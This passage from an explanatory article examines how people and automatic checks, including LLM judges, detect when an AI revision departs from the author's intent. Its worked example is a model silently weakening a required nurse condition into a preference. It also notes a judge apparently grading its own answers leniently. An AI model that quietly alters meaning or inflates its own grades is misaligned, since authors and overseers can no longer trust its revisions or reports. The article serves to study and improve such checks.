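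The same edit can also get different labels depending on whether people label phrases or sentences. Edit 6 inserts "which is an encouraging result", which is an addition at the phrase level but a modification at the sentence level. Lan and colleagues surveyed 24 labelling schemes for essays, Wikipedia articles, news and scientific papers. Many of the schemes separate surface changes from changes of meaning, but they define and divide the categories differently, which makes results hard to compare. Most of the research also labels each edit with only one purpose, and Lan and colleagues list labelling for several purposes as an open problem.

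Labelling each edit with only one comment fails when an edit serves two. Suppose the model had used the compromise sentence, "In four clinics, non-attendance fell after the reminders began." This serves C3 and C4, and perhaps C2. If the table allowed only one request per edit, the other requests would appear unaddressed. Dividing the sentence into smaller edits doesn't solve the problem, because the phrase "fell after the reminders began" makes the wording both more definite and more cautious.

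Allowing several links per edit makes it harder to say whether two people agree. Suppose one person links the compromise to C2, C3 and C4, and another links it only to C3 and C4. A test for exact matches would score this as complete disagreement. Lan and colleagues describe a measure that gives partial credit:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two people's sets of labels. They agree on two of the three links, so the overlap is 0.67. They can then discuss the link they disagree about, which depends on what C2's reviewer wanted.

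### Who can judge intent?

The author knows what the text should say, but an outside annotator has to infer it from the documents. Trained annotators reached an agreement of 0.78 on why authors made their edits, but they could have agreed on the wrong reasons. Outsiders can still judge whether a passage improved, as two of the researchers did for *LLM-REVal*, but they can't know whether the author would accept the new claim.

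Context makes the inference easier. Ruan and colleagues showed their annotators both versions of the whole paper, because someone who sees only one pair of sentences may mistake a renamed method for a different one. The same could happen with C4, where only a reader who knows the rest of the clinic report can tell that "non-attendance" is a new name for the old measure.

Even the whole document lacks some information. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of research on AI and peer review, reports that AI-written replies to reviewers became more accurate when the author gave even minimal guidance. Someone other than the author can check the revision using the list of claims and conditions from the third step in place of that guidance.

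The author has to infer the reviewers' intent. Au Yeung and colleagues interviewed authors who distinguished between a reviewer's literal remark and the concern behind it. One professor described a reviewer who asks a string of questions about a study's methods, such as whether a second person had coded the data. The professor would take this as a sign that the methods section was unclear, and would rewrite it without worrying much about each question. A table that treated each question as a separate request would show several omissions, even though the rewrite might satisfy the reviewer, so it helps to record the likely concern next to the literal request.

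Experience seems to matter when interpreting reviewers' comments. One PhD candidate said he sometimes thought he knew what a reviewer wanted until his supervisor told him the reviewer wanted something else. Experienced authors also rejected some suggested fixes because the reviewer had misunderstood the idea.

Au Yeung and colleagues then showed the authors videos of four imaginary AI tools. The authors liked tools that track tasks and connect remarks to passages in the paper. They preferred that the tools mark up the reviews rather than work in a separate chat. They were wary of tools that interpret reviewers' remarks. One worried that a tool would miss the tone and order of the remarks, and that he would overlook things if he concentrated on its output. Several would use such a tool only as a second check, after reading the reviews on their own.

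The study covers 14 people in one field who reacted to videos, so it shows what authors want but doesn't measure how accurate a real tool would be. *AutoSupervision* gives some support for the participants' caution. The best model at verifying revisions, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.50 out of 1 for judging whether a concern had been resolved and finding the evidence. GPT-5.5 helped produce the reference answers, so some of the lost marks may reflect disagreement between models.

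### Do readers notice when the meaning changes?

Checking a revision by hand depends on noticing small changes. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) reports experiments in which people read a short text twice and looked for a word that had changed. They usually noticed when "hat" became an unrelated word such as "dog". When "hat" became "cap", they noticed more often if the text had drawn attention to that detail, for example by first raising the question of which man got into trouble. The change from "only if" to "ideally where" is also a small shift in meaning, and none of the clinic comments draws attention to it.

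Readers did much better in *Change detection* (2010), where they compared pairs of sentences in which "flower" might become "plant" or "rose". Those who read both sentences in the same language noticed nearly all the changes, though the shorter texts may have made this easier. People in both studies knew that a word might change and saw the two versions one after the other, advantages that an author who reads only the revision doesn't have.

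No published experiment seems to measure how often authors miss a changed claim in a model's fluent revision. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023). In its survey of 64 professionals, most said they copied parts of a chatbot's revision into their draft by hand, but 17% said they used the new version as it was. The paper also introduces InkSync, an editor that shows each of GPT-4's suggestions as coloured insertions and deletions, like tracked changes, for the writer to accept or dismiss.

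Tracked changes were convenient, but they didn't clearly improve the text. In a first experiment, 52 people edited emails for a travel agency. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as tracked changes found them easier to use than those who saw them only in a chat window (4.3 against 3.2 on a five-point scale). Their emails had slightly fewer language errors and more personal recommendations, but neither difference was statistically significant.

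In a second experiment, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4 insert subtle factual errors into about half of its suggestions. The 35 participants stopped 23% of the errors when the editor only marked the edits. They stopped 44% when it also warned them about new information and suggested web searches to check it. When another participant then audited the finished email, the two checks together caught 73%.

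The clinic author would probably do better than 23%. The participants had only a few minutes per email, and the errors were about places that Laban and colleagues expected them not to know well, such as Madagascar. A marked edit showed them that a recommendation was new, but not whether it was true. The clinic author already knows that the service needs a nurse, so they only have to notice that the condition has changed.

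The warnings would be less useful for that kind of change. GPT-4's judgements about which of its edits added information matched a manual check of 200 edits 97.5% of the time. But "ideally where" adds no new information, so edit 9 would probably not trigger a warning.

Tracked changes are also harder to read when a model rewrites whole sentences. Many comparison programs match strings of characters and ignore meaning. Lan and colleagues give an example in which a writer replaces "went on to conduct" with "performed". The program shows the whole phrase as a deletion, although the writer made two edits, cutting "went on to" and swapping one verb for another. A heavily rewritten passage is easier to review by putting the old and new sentences side by side and checking whether each claim still holds under the same conditions.

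The gain from the separate audit suggests that a second check by a colleague may help. The colleague needs the original draft and the author's list of claims and conditions as well as the revision. From the revised sentence "Adoption makes sense, ideally where a nurse can answer replies" alone, the colleague couldn't tell that the author meant something stricter.

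## How well do automatic checks detect a departure from intent?

A colleague can't check every revision, and researchers can't read the thousands they test, so both need automatic checks. These checks measure something easier to compute than intent, such as a word count or the share of required changes made, so a revision can score well even if it drops a condition that matters to the author.

### Rule checks

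A rule check is a small program that answers yes or no. Five would be easy to write for the clinic report:

- The text contains "1,840" (C1).
- The phrase "missed appointments" no longer appears (C4).
- The text contains "£5" (C5).
- The text has at most 90 words.
- The last sentence is the same as in the draft.

The faulty revision passes the checks for C1, C5 and the last sentence, and fails the other two. Rules like these take almost no compute to run, return the same result every time and count correctly, which language models often fail to do.

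Automatic checks are also very literal. The fifth sentence of the draft says "missed their appointments", so if a model had changed the other two places but not this one, its revision would have passed the rule for C4. One of the programs that Harada and colleagues used counts a line as a bullet point only if it starts with an asterisk or a hyphen, so it would miss a list that used round symbols.

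A rule can also detect errors that a reader would miss. *WordEval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit Word files, describes an agent that typed bullet characters without creating a list. The page looked nearly the same as the correct one, but Word didn't treat the lines as a list. A program that reads the file's properties can detect the difference.

No simple rule can check C2 and C3, because a writer can express confidence or caution in too many ways. The nurse condition has the same problem. A search for "nurse" still finds the word in the faulty revision, although the condition is gone. A search for "only if" would detect the loss, but it would also reject a revision that uses "provided that", which keeps the nurse as a requirement.

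Requiring the whole sentence to stay the same is safer. Software testers similarly run two sets of tests on a repair, one that the program must start to pass and one that it must continue to pass. Wu and Wu based their contracts for office files on this principle. The requirement works for the clinic report because none of the five comments requires a change to the sentence about the nurse.

### Edit recall and edit precision

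If R is the set of edits that the comments require and M is the set of edits that the model made, then

edit recall = |M ∩ R| / |R|

edit precision = |M ∩ R| / |M|

Excluding C2 and C3, which conflict, the comments require five edits (one for C1, three for C4 and one for C5), and the model made four of them. The change to "clearly" counts as useful in the precision score because C2 called for it.

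The table shows these and three other scores for the faulty revision. The last column shows what the scores would have been if the model had kept "only if" and made all its other edits.

| Measure | Count | Score | Score with "only if" kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments fully applied | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Edit recall, without C2 and C3 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Edit precision | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
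| Conflicts flagged | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing limits kept | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Keeping the condition would have raised precision slightly and changed no other score. Leaving "Over six months" alone, instead of changing it to "Over a period of six months", would have raised precision by exactly the same amount, so none of these scores can distinguish a lost condition from three words of padding. An author could give serious edits more weight, but would first have to notice that this edit was serious.

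Precision also depends on how finely someone divides the edits, so two careful people could score the same revision differently.

Chen and colleagues measured damage to research reports more directly. A language model gave each point on their checklists a score s of 0 (absent), 0.5 (partly covered) or 1 (fully covered), before and after the revision. The share of covered points that got worse is the break rate:

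break rate = (number of points with s before > 0 and s after < s before) / (number of points with s before > 0)

Suppose the clinic author lists four points to protect: the fall from 12% to 9%, the cost of 4p, the nurse condition and the recommendation. The revised wording, "ideally where a nurse can answer replies", might still earn half a mark for the nurse condition, but any drop counts as damage, so the break rate is one in four, or 0.25. The rate would be the same if the model had deleted the cost instead, so the author should check which point got worse. The measure detects this change only because the author listed the nurse condition.

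### Vocabulary divergence and embedding distance

Other measures need no list of points or required edits, because they compare the revision with the draft as a whole. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Abdulhai and colleagues used on student essays, compares word frequencies. Let P(w) and Q(w) be the shares of the draft and the revision that consist of the word w, and let M(w) be the average of the two. Then

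JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The result ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the texts have no words in common.

If the only change to the clinic draft is from "only if" to "ideally where", the divergence is 0.026, the same as for a change to "provided that", which keeps the requirement. Reordering the sentence to "A nurse can answer replies only if adoption makes sense" gives a divergence of zero because the words are the same, although the condition is now reversed.

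Embedding distance is less tied to exact words. If a and b are the lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent the two texts, a common measure is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Comparing vectors of whole reports tolerates paraphrase better, but each vector mostly reflects the report's topic. A report in which a nurse is required and one in which a nurse is only preferred have almost the same content, so their vectors should be very similar.

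For their study of repeated edits, DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues tested eight general measures, including the number of changed characters, the longest sequence of words two texts share, three kinds of embedding and two LLM judges. They applied the measures to 9,851 edited documents and compared the results with scores from their own field-specific programs.

The best measure was GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, whose ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the researchers' scores (1 would mean the same ranking). But many of these documents were easy to score because the model had cut off or deleted much of the text. When Laban and colleagues kept only the documents within 20% of the original's length, the correlation fell to 0.47. Squaring this figure, they conclude that general measures capture less than 25% of the variance in their score. That applies only to these harder cases, since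 the same calculation for all the documents gives about 40%. The harder cases are the relevant ones for an author, though, because an author would notice large deletions without an automatic check.

Measures based on characters or word sequences tended to penalise harmless rewording, while embeddings and LLM judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked similar but contained serious errors. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts word by word, had the weakest correlation on the harder cases, at 0.28. It processes only the first 512 tokens, and most of the documents had 2,000 to 5,000, so most of the text was not compared.

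Laban and colleagues treat their own score as the correct answer, so some of the disagreement could come from errors in their programs. They tested the programs by deleting parts of documents and checking that the score fell in proportion.

Another problem with using distance from the draft to measure a revision is that nobody knows how far a good revision should be from the draft. DELEGATE-52 avoids this problem because every edit should be reversed, so the right answer is the original document. The clinic author asked for changes, so a distance of zero would mean that the model had ignored every comment.

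### Entailment tests

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. In an entailment test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a revision, the author can run the test in both directions:

claims kept = share of the draft's claims that the revision entails

claims supported = share of the revision's claims that the draft entails

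"Claims kept" falls when the model drops or weakens something, and "claims supported" falls when it adds something. In principle, the revised sentence about the nurse should lower both scores. It allows adoption without a nurse, so it doesn't entail the draft's condition. It also states that adoption makes sense, which the draft never says without the condition.

However, requested changes fail the test too. Six of the eight sentences in the faulty revision contain something that the draft doesn't entail, and reviewers had asked for it in three of them. If the author adds the facts in the comments to the draft, the number of patients and the price of a letter no longer fail. The word "clearly" still does, because C2 is a request, not a fact. That leaves four sentences for the author to read, including the one about the nurse, which is a much shorter list than a word-by-word comparison would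 produce.

Comparing one sentence at a time can also cause false alarms. If a model wrote "Adoption makes sense. It requires a nurse who can answer replies", the first sentence would fail the check on its own, although the second restores the condition. No published experiment seems to measure how well entailment tests detect lost conditions in revised texts.

Chen and colleagues used a similar test on citations. A language model split each report into single claims and compared each claim with the web pages it cited. It labelled the claim as supported, contradicted or without enough evidence. The researchers then calculated two rates:

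citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Citation faithfulness can be misleading without groundedness. A model could raise citation faithfulness to 100% by deleting every citation that failed to support its claim, but groundedness would not improve, because the unsupported claims would remain. An author whose report cites sources could measure both rates before and after a revision.

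### Structured comparison

A structured comparison divides the document into parts and specifies what may happen to each. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) does this for slides, using 183 editing tasks on 28 presentations made by people. For each task, it labels every shape on the slides to be edited as a target, which must change in a stated way, as acceptable, which may change within limits, or as forbidden, which must stay the same. A program could then score 157 of the tasks without using a language model as a judge.

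The "acceptable" label covers ambiguous requests. If someone asks for a new font in "all body text", it is unclear whether that includes footnotes. The program accepts either choice for the font but still penalises a change to a footnote's wording. Kim and colleagues used this label in 32 tasks. They also rescored the results, treating the shapes with this label first as forbidden and then as targets. Their own system's success rate fell by at most 5.5 percentage points, so the ambiguous cases had a limited effect on it.

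For the clinic report, the first five sentences would be targets, and the sentences about the nurse and the recommendation would be forbidden. The faulty revision would then fail because it changed the forbidden sentence about the nurse and added a sentence about "potential benefits". This check singles out the lost condition better than any of the earlier scores, and the author only has to mark which sentences the comments affect.

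An automatic check stops working when a comment requires changing the sentence that contains the condition. For example, a program that only checks for a start date would accept "Adoption makes sense from April".

The comparison would then have to represent the sentence's meaning. The DELEGATE-52 programs convert a recipe into lists of ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. A similar program for the clinic report might record "adoption" as a recommendation and "a nurse can answer replies" as a requirement, then detect that a revision had turned the requirement into a preference. Because arguments lack the standard form of a recipe, a language model would probably have to extract the claims, and it could make the same mistake as the model that revised the text.

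Even with good labels, an average can make a system look more reliable than it is. Kim and colleagues' slide editor scored above 97% on preservation with all five models they tried, but it completed only 67% to 75% of the tasks. The preservation score is the share of correctly targeted slides on which nothing else was damaged, so it doesn't measure whether the requested edit was right, and it leaves out slides where the system changed none of the targets.

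### Splitting comments into requirements

An LLM judge can check a comment more precisely if someone first splits it into requirements, each with a target and a change. In EditRecBench, the test introduced in *Edit Recommendation*, a judge labels each requirement as satisfied, contradicted or absent, and a request counts as met only if every requirement is satisfied. The labels also suit revised texts, but the test hasn't shown how well the method works on them because it grades predictions of a user's next request.

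The faulty revision would satisfy C1, C2 and C5 but contradict C3, since the first sentence became more confident. Labeling C3 a contradiction is more informative than labeling it an omission because it shows that the model moved the text away from what the reviewer wanted. C4 fits none of the labels well unless the author lists each place separately or adds a label for partly satisfied requirements.

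Splitting a request into requirements can introduce errors. To reduce them, a model in EditRecBench wrote the requirements and then checked them against a paraphrase of the request. The paraphrase has the same meaning, so it should satisfy every requirement. If it didn't, the model rewrote the list, for up to three rounds. The clinic author could use this test on a complicated comment before relying on a judge's verdict.

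The requirements cover only what the request asks for, so the nurse condition, which no comment mentions, has no label. An unrequested edit counts against the revision only if it conflicts with a requirement. The author can fix this by adding a requirement such as "sentence on adoption: keep the nurse as a necessary condition". A judge should then label the faulty revision as contradicting it.

### When are LLM judges reliable?

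Judges match people closely in some experiments and do badly in others.

| What the judge had to decide | Source | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the reply handle the conflict? | He and colleagues | Agreed with people on 98% of 400 replies |
| Which of two conflicting requirements did the reply meet? | He and colleagues | Agreed with people on 90% of 100 cases |
| Does the report cover this point? | Chen and colleagues | 96% agreement with people over 60 judgements |
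| Do these two requests ask for the same edit? | *Edit Recommendation* | Agreed with one person on 93 of 100 pairs |
| Did the answer follow all ten instructions? | Harada and colleagues | Passed 65.7% of answers, while a program passed 21.3% |
| How similar in meaning are these documents? | Laban and colleagues | Correlation of 0.47 with a specialised score on the harder cases |

The judges did well when they had to look for one thing that is usually stated openly, such as a reply's mention of a conflict. In the test by Harada and colleagues, the judge had to check ten instructions at once, and some required counting words, sentences or occurrences of a letter. A single missed error turned a failure into a pass. Laban and colleagues asked for one rating from 0 to 100 for each document. The documents were several pages long, and one wrong number could matter more than many reworded phrases.

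The figures from Harada and colleagues also show how lenient their judge was. With ten instructions, 78.7% of the answers broke at least one. Even if the judge passed every correct answer, it must also have passed at least 56% of the faulty ones. With five instructions, the judge passed 81.5% of answers and the program passed 57.4%, so the judge must have passed at least 57% of the faulty ones. The judge may therefore have been about equally lenient in both cases, and the gap between its pass rate and the program's may have grown mainly because longer lists produced more faulty answers. The program's figures match GPT-4o's own results, so GPT-4o seems to have graded its own answers, which may have made it more lenient.

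Some of the high agreement rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen and colleagues checked only points that the judge had already marked as damaged, so their result shows that the judge rarely marked an intact point as damaged, but not how often it missed a damaged one. Missing a damaged point would be the worse error for the clinic author.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, most replies ignored the conflict, so a judge that classified every reply as ignoring it would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The 98% is far better, but the choice of judge affected the results more than this figure suggests. GPT-4o classified 72% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies as ignoring the conflict, while Gemini 2.5 Pro classified only 54% that way. People agreed with GPT-4o on 94 of those 100 replies and with Gemini on 82.

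These results suggest asking a judge narrow questions. "Does the revised text still make a nurse a requirement for adoption?" is about one sentence, while "Does this revision preserve the author's intent?" requires an overall impression, like the 0-to-100 rating. When He and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether an answer met a requirement, they told it to copy the relevant sentences exactly before giving a verdict. The clinic author could give a judge the same instruction, then check the quotation in a few seconds even without trusting the verdict.

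Running the judge several times can show which verdicts are doubtful. EditRecBench uses the majority of three votes, and all three agreed on 96.3% of samples. When a person checked 100 pairs, unanimous verdicts were right for 91 of 96, but split verdicts were right for only two of four. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a split vote is still a sensible reason for the author to check the edit. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because a model can make the same mistake three times.

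Cost is rarely a reason for an author to avoid such a check. Laban and colleagues considered GPT-5.4 too expensive for their experiment at about $4 per 1,000 judgements, but that is less than half a cent per judgement.

### Can a model tell whether a revision resolved a concern?

AutoSupervision, Li and colleagues' July 2026 test, comes closest to having a judge check a real revision. It uses the sample of 8,790 concerns from *Nature Communications* reviews mentioned earlier, which counts a concern again if it came up in a later round. For each one, a model reads the concern, the authors' reply and the revised paper, then has to decide whether the revision resolved the concern and identify the passages that show this.

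Claude Opus 4.8's verification score of 0.501, the best of any model, doesn't mean that it was right half the time. The score is an average of three F1 scores, where P is precision and R is recall:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

verification = (F1 for the verdict + F1 for the visible change + F1 for the evidence) / 3

The verdict is "resolved", "partially resolved" or "unresolved", and the visible change is clear, partial or absent. The evidence is a set of passages from the review and the reply that support the verdict.

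Li and colleagues score the verdict by calculating F1 separately for each label and averaging the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The reference answers contain 8,265 resolved concerns, 434 partially resolved ones and 91 unresolved ones. A program that always answered "resolved" would be right 94% of the time but would score just 0.32. This scoring makes sense because an author uses a checker to find the few concerns that remain, but a model could be right about most concerns and still score around 0.5.

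The reference answers are themselves uncertain. GPT-5.5 extracted the concerns and labelled them, with access to later remarks in which reviewers sometimes confirmed that a problem was gone. The tested models didn't receive those remarks. Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled 1,600 of the concerns again and agreed with GPT-5.5's verdict on 84.8%. That sounds high, but nearly every concern was resolved, so the two models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

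κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was only 0.26, which implies that about 79% agreement would be expected by chance. The two models agreed even less on the evidence, with an F1 of 0.44. A score near 0.5 may therefore partly reflect unclear answers.

GPT-5.5 was graded against labels it had produced itself. This may have helped it identify the kind of concern a reviewer raised, where it scored 0.754 and the next best model 0.708. It had no visible advantage in verification, where it scored 0.455 and several other models did better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 0.376 to 0.490 in verification after training on similar examples. It may have learned to check revisions better or to predict how GPT-5.5 labels them.

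Li and colleagues also varied what GPT-5.5 could read.

| Information given to GPT-5.5 | Verification score |
| --- | --- |
| The concern | 0.042 |
| The concern and the authors' reply | 0.236 |
| The concern and the revised paper | 0.394 |
| All three | 0.455 |

The revised paper helped more than the reply did, which is another reason not to rely on the revising model's own account of its changes. Part of the gain from adding the reply comes from how the score is defined, since some of the evidence a model must find is in the reply.

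Models did better at finding where a paper addressed a concern, with an F1 of 0.719 for Claude Opus 4.8. That score isn't directly comparable with the verification score, but it suggests that a model could usefully point the author to the passage for each comment and let the author decide whether the passage is good enough.

AutoSupervision can't show whether a model would notice the lost nurse condition. The models read the revised paper without the earlier version, and they judged only the concerns that reviewers had raised. The papers had also all been accepted after expert authors revised them and reviewers checked the result. A model's first attempt at a batch of comments probably leaves more concerns unresolved than these papers did.

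Imperfect checking can still improve a revision. In a trial with ten papers, GPT-5.5 revised each paper twice, with or without feedback from another model that had checked the first revision. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two revisions without knowing which model, if any, had given feedback. Feedback from GLM-5.2 produced the most improvements. Without feedback, GPT-5.5 still resolved some concerns in its second revision but made more of the others worse. The comparison covered only the reviewers' concerns, so it wouldn't have recorded damage to a claim no reviewer mentioned.
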